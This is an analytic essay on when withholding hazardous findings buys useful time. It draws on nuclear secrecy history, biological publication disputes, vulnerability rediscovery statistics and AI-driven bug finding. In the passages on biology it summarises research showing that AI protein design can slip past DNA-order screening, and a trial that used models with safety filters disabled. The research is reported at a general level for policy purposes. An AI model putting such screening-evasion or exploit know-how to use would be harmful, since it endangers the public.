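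Anthropic had one good reason to wait. The reviewers had the results for only two weeks, and their assessment allowed everyone else to treat the attack as harmless. If Anthropic had published a few days after sending the drafts, the first reaction might have come from people who, like Aaronson at first, knew only that somebody had an attack on the new standards. The company could perhaps have published the papers the week before with a short note that the review was still under way.

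Earlier publication would not have ended the rumours, because some of them may have been about the findings the labs were still keeping secret. The lattice papers appeared on 30 November and seemed to explain all the speculation, but only for two days.

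## What do the nuclear and biological publication disputes show?

Physicists faced much the same choice in the spring of 1939, soon after the discovery that a neutron, a particle from an atom's core, can split a uranium atom. If each split releases enough neutrons to split more atoms, it starts a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct how some physicists tried to keep secret whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction.

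Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted laboratories outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Under his plan, authors would still send their papers to journals, but the journals would delay printing them, and cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. The journals' records would have let authors prove later what they had known and when, as a modern commitment does. Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first raised the idea of secrecy with him, but he later agreed to delay his group's paper. Prominent British physicists also backed the plan.

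Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They thought a bomb was many years away, doubted that every laboratory would keep the pact, and feared losing credit and funding. They had also seen a news report that wrongly said an American group had already published their result. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed their estimate that each split releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research. The inaccurate estimate was enough to prompt this, although it gave no information about how to build a reactor or a bomb.

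Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep it secret. Later that year German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to a much rarer material and never obtained enough of it.

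Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The Germans had not yet made their own measurement when Fermi agreed not to publish it. If his figure had been in print, they might still have trusted their own, but the disagreement would have given them a reason to repeat the measurement.

Secrecy also failed when physicists did not realize that their work was sensitive. In May 1940 Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new element suitable for a bomb. On 15 June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the same process because they had not seen its connection to fission. Nobody could have warned them without revealing part of the secret. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, set up a committee to review American papers on fission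 before publication. The committee cleared harmless papers and promised the other authors that theirs would eventually be published with the original date. According to Bernstein, in *Secrets*, the details of the discovery of plutonium, the element Turner had predicted, stayed out of print until after the war.

### How the silence looked from Moscow

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov went through foreign journals to catch up on fission. He found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on it for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library. He concluded that these countries must be working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

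How much he could learn from the silence depended on how likely the journals were to go quiet without a secret programme. Suppose he had thought there was a 5% chance of such a programme, and a 90% chance that it would silence the journals. If the chance of silence without a programme was only 1%, the silence would raise his estimate to 83%. But many physicists had left their usual research for other war work. If that made the chance of silence without a programme 30%, his estimate would rise only to 14%. When an AI lab stops publishing on one subject in peacetime, there are fewer innocent explanations.

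Soviet leaders also had evidence from spies, who had reported on the British and American work since 1941. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that these reports made the Kremlin more interested in its own nuclear scientists. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick to lure the Soviet Union into a costly dead end. History Today's *Radioactive Leak* says he lost some of his doubts after receiving material from the British spy John Cairncross and later from a source inside the British project. Flyorov's inference was sound, but the spies' reports probably mattered more to Soviet leaders.

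Breit's committee could have hidden the gap better by encouraging scientists to keep publishing harmless fission papers. Writing them would have taken the scientists' time, and readers might still have guessed the secret from the absence of the best-known names.

### What the Smyth Report gave away

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 showed that an atomic bomb was possible. Six days later the US government released the Smyth Report, an official history of the bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, describes the report's approach to openness as "a very delicate game" (Wellerstein, *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, 2012).

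The Manhattan Project's scientists wanted citizens to have the facts, while its military head, General Leslie Groves, wanted an official limit on what anyone could say. He kept the technical details secret but allowed the broad outline, including which ways of producing the bomb's material had worked, because he thought people could easily learn that much from newspapers. His critics replied that the outline showed others which steps to take, and that anyone who followed it would work out the details along the way.

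In Bostrom's terms, Groves was guarding against data hazards and his critics were worried about idea hazards. The way hints shorten a search supports the critics, since the first few bits remove most of the search. A government that knows which methods worked can avoid building expensive plants for the ones that did not. But Groves was right that the outline would have been hard to keep secret, because thousands of people had worked on the project.

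One deletion from the report backfired. The first printing, of about 1,000 copies, included a sentence about an unforeseen effect that had nearly stopped the large American reactors from working. The edition Princeton University Press published a month later omitted that sentence. The Russian translation mostly followed the Princeton edition but included the omitted sentence word for word. When the American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed this in 1948, he concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had studied the report in great detail, and that nobody should hope such passages would go unnoticed.

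By comparing two versions, the translators could see which sentence somebody had thought worth removing. Attackers now do the same with software patches. The deletion was unlikely to keep the information secret anyway, because the British edition of 1945 still contained the sentence.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Nobody can say how much time the Smyth Report saved it, because Soviet spies, including Klaus Fuchs, had supplied far more detailed information.

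### Three physicists with a library

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, began testing how far a country could get toward building a bomb without access to secrets. It asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design one using only unclassified sources. A third later joined them, and one of the first two left. The project became known as the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would be next to build a bomb.

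Livermore took more care to avoid giving hints than most designers of AI benchmarks do today. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains that the laboratory isolated the physicists and required all communication with the supervising committee to be in writing, to avoid leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The committee answered only what the physicists asked, even when it could see that they were going the wrong way.

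The physicists submitted a design in December 1966. By then the project had taken about three person-years, almost half of it on the final report and other documentation. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, the physicists acknowledged that they had two advantages over the wartime scientists: a large literature published since 1945 and the knowledge that a bomb could be built.

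Livermore called the experiment a success, and one of the physicists recalled a senior colleague telling them that their bomb would have made a "pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that the design was shown to work. Censors had blacked out most of the evaluation, but according to the surviving passages, Livermore's calculations differed from some of the physicists' numbers, and the physicists' confidence in the bomb's power seemed unwarranted. He therefore calls it "unwarranted, if not actually misleading" to cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design.

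He wrote this before the release of the 2025 documents, in which Livermore states plainly that the experiment succeeded. Those documents don't settle the matter, because censors removed most of the technical evidence from them too. "Success" may also mean only that the laboratory's experts found the design credible.

Livermore's supervisor also ranked the participants in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three could have done it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about amateurs. It is better evidence about a government that can hire a few good graduates, which was the case Livermore had in mind.

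The experiment left out the hardest part, because its rules excluded producing the nuclear material, engineering and manufacture. An appendix to the report estimated that the plants for the material would cost $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees. If each physicist cost $50,000 a year, including overheads, the three person-years of design work cost $150,000. A hint that eliminated all the design work would therefore have saved the equivalent of about 0.25% of the cost of building the plants.

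### The lawsuit that confirmed a guess

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on the principle behind the hydrogen bomb. The journalist Howard Morland, who had little scientific training and no access to classified information, had worked out the principle from public sources and interviews. The government sued, and in March a federal judge barred the magazine from publishing the article.

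Government lawyers argued that a collection of public facts can become secret when somebody combines them correctly. This is reasonable as a claim about search effort, since choosing the right facts from a large literature is most of the work. But to win the case, officials had to tell the court that the article contained secret information. Until then, readers could not have told Morland's theory from any other amateur's. The lawsuit confirmed that he was broadly right, much as Hoskinson's hash confirmed DeBono's guess at a title.

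It also attracted other searchers. One found a sensitive weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons, set out similar ideas in a letter that a Madison newspaper printed in September. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. No country is publicly known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help, which is unsurprising because the design is such a small part of the work.

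### Three disputes in biology

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, separately produced altered viruses related to H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual substitute for people in flu research. That December a US government advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the teams publish their conclusions but omit the details that would let others repeat the work.

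Fouchier had already made the most important hint public in September, when he announced at a conference that H5N1 could spread easily between mammals. Some virologists had doubted that it ever could. Leaving out the methods could still make a search take longer, but it could no longer hide that the search would succeed.

The board reversed itself in March 2012, unanimously for Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The researchers had clarified their results, including how dangerous the viruses were to the ferrets, and the board had heard more about how the findings could help people who monitor outbreaks. It had also become clear that the details could not practically be given to those people alone. Both papers appeared in full within three months. The split vote suggests that the case for publishing was far from overwhelming, but withholding the details would have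 left health officials with a warning they could not act on.

In the horsepox dispute, the researchers could argue that people already knew the work was feasible. A team at the University of Alberta had assembled horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Critics objected that publishing the work in 2018 would show others how to recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated. The lead scientist, David Evans, replied that this had been possible in principle since 2002, when another team made poliovirus from scratch.

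The two sides were talking about different readers. A virologist who was already nearly sure it could be done learned little from the news, while someone who had never considered it learned much more. Evans's reply also covers only the result, but the paper described methods too, and those could save even an expert some work.

In 2013, by contrast, scientists at California's public health department described what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence, because they thought no existing antitoxin would work against it. Two years later, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The sequence is now public.

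The decision was sensible given what the authors knew, because they could publish the sequence later but couldn't retract it once it was out. But their reason for secrecy was a scientific claim, which others could not check as easily without the sequence. A lab that withholds a flaw because "no defence exists" could make the same mistake.

### Data that only some people may see

By 2025 biologists had built the kind of restricted channel that the flu board had lacked. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. In *Science* that October, Wittmann and colleagues reported that AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite harmful ones so that some screening programs missed them. They worked only on computers and did not make any of the proteins.

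The researchers borrowed their procedure from software security. They told the screening companies and other specialists about the problem privately, helped them develop patches, and published afterwards. With the patches, the screening programs caught about 97% of the rewritten versions most likely to work.

The paper explains the problem and the general approach, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds the more hazardous data and code. IBBIS checks who is asking and why, and approved users sign an agreement. The material is divided into tiers by how dangerous it is, so a researcher who needs only a summary doesn't receive the code. The arrangement also allows data to be released if they stop being hazardous, and provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Under similar rules, the botulinum sequence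 could have gone to antitoxin researchers at once and to everyone else later.

Tiered access still leaves the paper's main hint public, because anyone can read that AI redesign defeats some screening. A capable follower could try to regenerate the data, since many of the design tools are freely available. Any approved user could also leak the data. The authors' best protection was to improve the screening before they published, so a follower who repeats the work will find most of the gap closed.

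A claim is also easier to believe when a third party controls access to the withheld details. Google alone decided what others could examine when it withheld its quantum circuits. A sceptic who applies to IBBIS doesn't need the authors' permission, although the public still has to trust the people IBBIS approves.

Governments are starting to restrict access too. A November 2025 US executive order calls for "uniform and stringent data access and management processes" for outside collaborators on government projects that combine AI and biology. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) takes this as a sign that even publicly funded work in the field may not be open.

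### Is practical skill the real barrier?

The most common objection to this caution is that biology depends on practical skill, so a hint about a method is worth little if someone can read the method itself and still fail in the lab. Specialists call this skill tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down.

AI makes it possible to test this. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). If knowledge were the main barrier, giving beginners such a model should help them a great deal.

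*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with their safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants tried to complete five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and the graders did not know which group had produced each result.

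Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Everyone had expected more successes and a clear benefit from AI.

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI ranges from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

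Other measures favour AI slightly. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. At growing cells, the easiest core task, the AI group had a 69% success rate, against 55% for the internet group, and finished about six days sooner. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks put the typical benefit at 1.4 times, but its range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes 1, which would mean no benefit. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text.

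AI helped beginners far more on computer-based biology problems, which don't require handling cells. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The contrast seems to support the view that the obstacle for beginners is hands-on lab skill.

But some of the failures in the laboratory began with bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's notebooks and conversations for one of the core tasks. Participants had to choose the right starting materials and method, which takes analysis but no manual skill. The original study recorded 56 people as requesting the correct materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had the right materials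 and method in their final attempt, and 12 of those succeeded, so the success rate for the practical part was 41%, about double the 21% implied by the original count.

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 went wrong in the analysis and 17 failed afterwards. If a hint had given all 60 the right choice and 41% had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, so a repeat of the trial might show a larger benefit.

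The skill barrier may also be lower than it sounds. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes routine laboratory skills, which people can learn in weeks or months, from the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. It notes that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022. The trial partly supports the paper's argument, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. However, the later tasks were much harder, and most participants did not complete them in eight weeks of practice.

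The trial shows that mid-2025 AI didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists. A real beginner would face further obstacles, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up equipment. The trial doesn't measure the effect of hints directly, since both groups had the same goals and the same stocked laboratory. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and may be missing only an idea.

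### Which lessons carry over to software

Writing an exploit requires nothing like a plutonium plant, and a working exploit is very easy to copy. Suppose 100 people follow a hint and each has a 5% chance of success. If the hint is for laboratory work, about five of them succeed, and the other 95 gain little unless someone trains and equips them. If it is for a software exploit, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one succeeds, and that person can send the exploit to all the others. Low average skill among followers therefore gives some protection in biology, but the risk in software depends mostly on the most skilled follower.

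Groves's policy of publishing the outline and guarding the details is also weaker for software. It worked as well as it did because the details of a bomb took years of engineering to recover. An AI agent that knows which software component to examine can often recover the details of a flaw in an afternoon. Exploits for difficult flaws are the main exception, and models are getting better at writing them.

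A maintainer can repair a software flaw, after which knowing about it no longer helps an attacker against machines that have installed the update. The physicists had no comparable fix for the knowledge that a bomb was possible. DNA screening is closer to software because it can also be patched, and it is the biological case where coordinated disclosure worked best. The encryption broken in 2026 falls in between, because the replacement exists but will take years to install everywhere.

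The field matters much less for what outsiders can infer from a lab's behaviour. Flyorov learned where to look from the absence of fission papers in journals, the Soviet translators from a deleted sentence and Hansen from a lawsuit. None of them needed the withheld details. An AI lab gives similar clues when it removes a paragraph from a report, suddenly refuses one kind of question or asks a researcher to take down a post. Software can now check for such changes continuously, which makes them harder to hide than they were in 1942.

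## When does withholding a finding buy useful time?

Keeping Fermi's carbon measurement secret was useful because the Germans who repeated it got it wrong. A lab that withholds a finding today can't count on others making a similar mistake. Somebody else is likely to find the same thing eventually without any hint, so secrecy gives defenders useful time only if they finish their repairs first. Several studies have measured how often people independently rediscover ordinary software flaws, though their data come from before AI bug-finding was common.

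### How often do two people find the same flaw?

The first serious estimate, from the mid-2000s, suggested that separate people hardly ever find the same flaw. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla took 1,391 flaws from a US government database and estimated how long each had been in its program before anyone found it. He then fitted a curve that treats every remaining flaw as equally likely to be found next. The average wait was 48.6 months, or about 0.25 finds a year for any given flaw.

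Rescorla thought even this was too high, because where the evidence was unclear he had chosen assumptions that favoured frequent rediscovery. When he looked at single programs, or at flaws introduced in a single year, he mostly found no clear decline in the rate of new finds. If the supply of flaws never runs down, it must be enormous, and two people will rarely find the same one. He concluded that publishing a flaw, even with its patch, may do more harm than good, since it mostly tells attackers about flaws they would not have found.

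But Rescorla had measured only how long it took for a flaw to be found the first time. Ozment replied in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* by counting second finders. Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 credited finders for 182 flaws. Ozment read the finders' reports or wrote to them, and confirmed that two or three people had independently found 14 of the flaws (7.7%) before the patch came out. Microsoft usually took less than three months to produce a patch. If 90 days was typical, 7.7% corresponds to about 0.3 finds per flaw per year, slightly above the rate Rescorla considered too high.

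In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) assembled a much larger sample of mostly severe flaws from four projects, and 12.7% had a second finder. Their first version gave higher rates for the Chrome and Firefox browsers, partly because it counted duplicates generated by Google's automated tests, and they corrected it three months later. The low figure for the encryption library OpenSSL is based on two cases out of 57. It also omits Heartbleed, the most famous rediscovery, because OpenSSL's records list only one of the two teams that found the flaw within days of each other in 2014.

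The lowest yearly figure comes from the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), which used data on more than 200 exploits from a private group of vulnerability researchers. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.8% of the flaws the group held.

| Study | Sample | What counted as a second find | Share found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescorla | 1,391 known flaws | Nothing; estimated from first finds | At most 22% in a year |
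| Ozment | 182 Microsoft flaws, 2002–2004 | Another independent finder before the patch | 7.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | 2,679 flaws, 2009–2017 | A report from a different party | OpenSSL 3.5%, Chrome 10.8%, Firefox 14.0%, Android 21.9% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Over 200 private exploits, 2002–2016 | Public disclosure by an outsider | 0.9% in 90 days, 5.8% in a year, 40% in 14 years |
| Atefi and colleagues | About 31,000 browser reports, 2008–2022 | A report from a different person | Chromium 8.6%, Firefox 9.3% |

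The last row is from *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023). The percentages are for publicly released versions of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

### Why the estimates differ

The studies looked at different groups of searchers. Browser makers pay rewards for flaws, so many people search the same code, often with the same tools. BUSBY's researchers wanted flaws they could turn into exploits. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look for different flaws, using different methods, than people who report what they find.

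The counting periods also differ. Once a patch is public, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so the studies based on reports effectively stop counting then. A project that patches slowly will show more rediscoveries than one that patches quickly, even if people search both equally hard. BUSBY's flaws had no patch to end the counting period, and some stayed secret for over a decade.

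RAND's figures are also consistent with a higher rate. Ablon and Bogart estimate that an exploit survives 6.9 years on average before somebody discloses its flaw. If the rate is constant, that is about 0.14 finds a year, or a 13% chance of a find in the first year, more than twice RAND's headline 5.8%. The 5.8% is a median over one-year periods, while the lifetime estimate uses only the 127 exploits with suitable records, so the two need not match. The 13% figure is much closer to the browser studies' results.

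None of the studies can measure what attackers find and keep secret. Ablon and Bogart used public disclosures as a weak stand-in for an adversary's secret stock of flaws. Nobody outside can check their data either, as Herr and colleagues complain. In the two browsers they studied, Atefi and colleagues could identify only 55 flaws that attackers had used, and these tended to be more severe than the ones outsiders reported.

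Ozment lists reasons why different people find the same flaw. They may use similar tools, or the sensitive part of a program may be small. A new product may have obvious mistakes that many users run into. Or somebody may describe a new kind of flaw or draw attention to a neglected kind of program, and others start looking there. In late 2004, for example, people published 22 flaws in graphics libraries within three months. Similar tools probably matter more now than they did then, because so many searchers use the same few AI models.

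### The risk during a 90-day embargo

Suppose independent finders arrive at an average rate of λ a year. In a very short interval, the chance that nobody arrives is 1 minus λ times the length of the interval. Multiplying these chances over a whole embargo of t years gives e^(−λt), so the chance that at least one person arrives is:

1 − e^(−λt)

| Finds a year | Within 90 days | Within a year | Within five years |
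|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.5% | 6% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 2 | 39% | 86% | Over 99.9% |

The first rate matches RAND's yearly figure and the second is a little below Rescorla's. The third is hypothetical and assumes AI makes rediscovery ten times as common as in the second row.

A 5% risk may be acceptable for one flaw. But if all 4,866 flaws not yet marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger stayed secret for another 90 days, outsiders would find about 70 of them at the lowest rate, 230 at the middle rate and 1,900 at the highest.

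If one in ten finders is an attacker, a rate of 2 finds a year means 0.2 attackers a year, and the risk from them falls back to 5%. An attacker also needs time to build an exploit. BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days, although an AI agent may need far less.

Real rediscoveries come early, whereas the formula assumes a constant rate. By three months, 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws in Herr and colleagues' sample had a second finder, well above the 5% that a rate of 0.2 predicts. More than 60% of the rediscoveries came within the first month. In Atefi and colleagues' fitted curve for Chromium, an unpatched flaw is about 23 times less likely to be rediscovered on the 90th day than on the first.

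They suggest that only a limited number of flaws are easy to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time. Suppose a tenth of all flaws are easy and each is found 10 times a year on average, while the rest are hard and each is found 0.05 times a year. Somebody then finds about 10% of all flaws in the first 90 days, nearly all of them easy, and only another 4% in the rest of the year. The maintainer of a popular program should therefore hurry to fix a common type of flaw, since most of the risk comes in the first few weeks. For a very obscure flaw, a few extra weeks of testing the patch add little risk.

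A flaw's long history without discovery is weaker evidence that it will stay hidden once new kinds of searchers start looking. The OpenBSD flaw survived 27 years of human review before an AI search costing under $20,000 found it.

### Secrets that expire as models get cheaper

No comparable study appears to exist from the period since AI bug-finding became common, but there have been some coincidences. AISLE and Anthropic reported the same OpenSSL flaw 63 days apart, Calif and OpenAI reported the same PHP flaw on the same day, and two labs separately found weaknesses in widely used encryption. But people notice coincidences and have no reason to mention findings that nobody duplicated, so these cases don't show how often duplication happens.

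Labs could compare their lists of flaws to estimate how often they find the same ones and how many there are to find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish they catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. If two labs had each found 200 flaws in the same program and 20 were on both lists, each lab would know that the other had found a tenth of the flaws on its list. The program would contain roughly 200 × 200 / 20 = 2,000 flaws that the labs' models can find. The true total would probably be higher, because both labs would tend to find the easy ones.

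Falling AI prices give a rough idea of how long a withheld finding may stay secret. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that pace, a search that costs $20,000 today would cost about $1,500 in a year and $120 in two. A finding can therefore stop being secret without a leak, because many more people can afford the search that uncovers it.

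This also lets us express the value of a hint in time. On the highest estimate for the OpenBSD flaw, knowing the right file made the search 400 times cheaper. A follower without the hint would have to wait about 2.3 years for prices to fall that far. If the campaign's cost is instead split equally among all its findings, the hint makes the search only 11 times cheaper, and the wait would be about 11 months.

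These conversions are crude. The price of answering benchmark questions may not track the price of searching a large program, and benchmark prices fall at very different rates on different tests. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell about 750-fold in under 18 months. The conversions also don't apply to the wages of the people who check the reports, which have not fallen 13-fold.

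Cheaper searches should also raise the rate of finds during a long embargo. Suppose the rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows 13-fold annually, as it might if total spending on searches stayed the same and every run were equally productive. Compared with a constant rate, this growth raises the chance of a second finder within 90 days only from 5% to 7%, but the chance within a year from 18% to 61%. That is probably too pessimistic, since many of the extra runs would find the same easy flaws again. Still, falling prices weaken the case for a year of secrecy much more than the case for three months.

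### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that publishing helps attackers little if they would soon have had the knowledge anyway or lack the skill to use it. Publishing helps defenders a lot if they can turn the knowledge into a working remedy and get it to the people at risk. Disclosing software flaws often favours defenders because a patch can reach most users quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers cannot assume the same of their own work, since some harmful uses have no such remedy. For example, no update can stop people from believing a faked voice.

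A critic could object that the framework lists the factors that matter but doesn't weight them, so a lab can reach whichever answer it prefers. AI has also changed one of the main factors, attacker skill, because attackers can now use a model to make up for some of the skill they lack. Defenders can use models too, but they still have to distribute the remedy.

A calculation by Rescorla shows that the case for withholding a flaw weakens when patches are installed faster. Suppose that publishing a flaw with its patch leads to attacks that cost society $100 million before everyone has installed the patch. If the finder keeps quiet and an attacker later finds the flaw, secret attacks cost $50 million before the flaw becomes public, and attacks after that cost another $100 million. Publishing is better only if the chance of a malicious rediscovery exceeds 100/150, or 67%. If automatic updates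 cut the cost of attacks after publication to $20 million, the threshold drops to 20/70, or 29%.

Rescorla compared publishing a flaw with telling nobody. Coordinated disclosure is a third option. It is usually better than either when someone can patch the flaw within weeks, because the maintainer prepares the fix while the risk of rediscovery is still small.

Both withholding and publishing are harder to justify when the repair takes years. Nobody knows how often others would find the encryption weaknesses, and figures from browsers may not apply to mathematics. At 0.2 finds a year, the chance that someone else finds them would be about 11% by mid-2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have moved their own systems to new encryption, and 56% by the start of 2031, the official American and British goal. Withholding the method would then protect organisations that move early, but probably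 not those that move late. Publishing it at once would expose both groups, so the delay still seems worthwhile if the warning is convincing enough to make people start. Advocates of openness can fairly reply that many organisations ignore a warning until they see the evidence.

### What defenders gain from cheap rediscovery

Cheap rediscovery also helps people who fix flaws. A maintainer who hears that one function mishandles file paths can ask a model to look for the same mistake elsewhere, as Madhavapeddy did with cohttp. If searching is cheap enough, she can also check each release before it ships, using the same models attackers use, without waiting for a report. Atefi and colleagues' browser data suggest that searching before release is worthwhile, because developers seem to catch many of the easy flaws before a version reaches the public.

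The defender even benefits from so many searchers using the same models. If her model tends to find the same flaws as an attacker's, fixing those flaws leaves the attacker mostly with ones his model is bad at finding. This is a reason to give defenders strong models early, as Project Glasswing did, and to publish methods that make searches cheaper to run.

The usual objection is that an attacker needs only one flaw. If a defender fixes 80 of 100 flaws, the attacker still has 20 to choose from. Fixing flaws also hasn't become easier as quickly as finding them has. Publishing a better search method therefore favours defenders where they can fix what they find, and attackers where repairs are already years behind.

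### Would slowing the research help?

Shafi Goldwasser objects that slowing legitimate research does not stop adversaries, an argument the AI companies cited in December. If adversaries continue while everyone else pauses, they are more likely to find a weakness first.

A simple example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose legitimate labs would find a certain weakness at a rate of 0.4 a year and adversaries at 0.1. The adversaries then have a 0.1/(0.4 + 0.1) = 20% chance of finding it first. If the labs stop looking, only the adversaries can find it, and the defenders get no warning.

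However, the two rates may not be independent. Adversaries learn from what legitimate labs publish and announce, and from what spies can steal from those labs. If a pause removed enough hints to halve the adversaries' rate, their average wait would double from 10 years to 20. Giving up an early warning for that extra time is worthwhile only if defenders were unlikely to use the warning. For encryption, the warning is probably worth more than the extra time, because the replacement already exists.

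But Goldwasser's argument is about doing the research, so a lab can accept it and still withhold a result, which is roughly what the labs did in December.

### Who gets to keep the secret?

Secrecy gives power to whoever holds the finding, and everyone else has to trust them. A government that knows of a flaw can use it for spying, and the companies that found the encryption weaknesses know which systems to replace first, including their own.

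A low rate of rediscovery makes an embargo safer, but it also makes a permanent stockpile more attractive. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, US officials reviewing the flaws their government holds would rarely choose to disclose them, even if they acted in good faith.

Ablon and Bogart give arguments for and against stockpiling secret flaws. If different parties rarely find the same flaws, flaws may be plentiful, so fixing one gives people only modest protection because an attacker can usually find another. Low overlap may also mean that flaws are very hard to find, so a secret one is fairly safe. The argument against stockpiling is that any chance of an adversary finding the same flaw is too high when the consequences could be severe.

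Secrets can also be stolen, and the rediscovery figures don't account for theft. *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) cites the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks as reminders that criminals can use the same flaws as governments if nobody patches them. WannaCry relied on a flaw that had leaked from the NSA, so the chance of independent rediscovery didn't matter.

The best argument for telling only a few people about a finding is that a larger group leaks more. Those few can benefit from what they know, and a fixed deadline for publication partly solves this by limiting how long they can do so, without telling anyone else in the meantime. Encryption is again the difficult case, because any deadline long enough for the repairs gives the people who know years of advantage.

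### The least cautious holder

A secret with several holders lasts only until one of them publishes it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this leads to too much publication even when everyone means well. Each holder estimates, with some error, whether publishing would do more good than harm. The first to publish tends to be the one whose error made publishing look best.

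Suppose that publishing a finding would be harmful, and that each person who holds it independently has a 10% chance of misjudging this and publishing. With five holders, the chance that at least one publishes is 41%, and with 20 it is 88%. If the five took a vote and obeyed the majority, the chance would fall below 1%. The paper therefore recommends that holders give weight to what the others think, even when they are confident in their own judgement.

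Joliot's team did not do this in 1939, and its refusal was enough to defeat Szilard's plan. Chainguard's early release of the PHP fixes may be a more recent example, although its chief executive believed attacks had already begun. If he had been right, waiting for the others would have left customers exposed. The usual argument against deferring to a group is that the person who disagrees may know something the rest do not.

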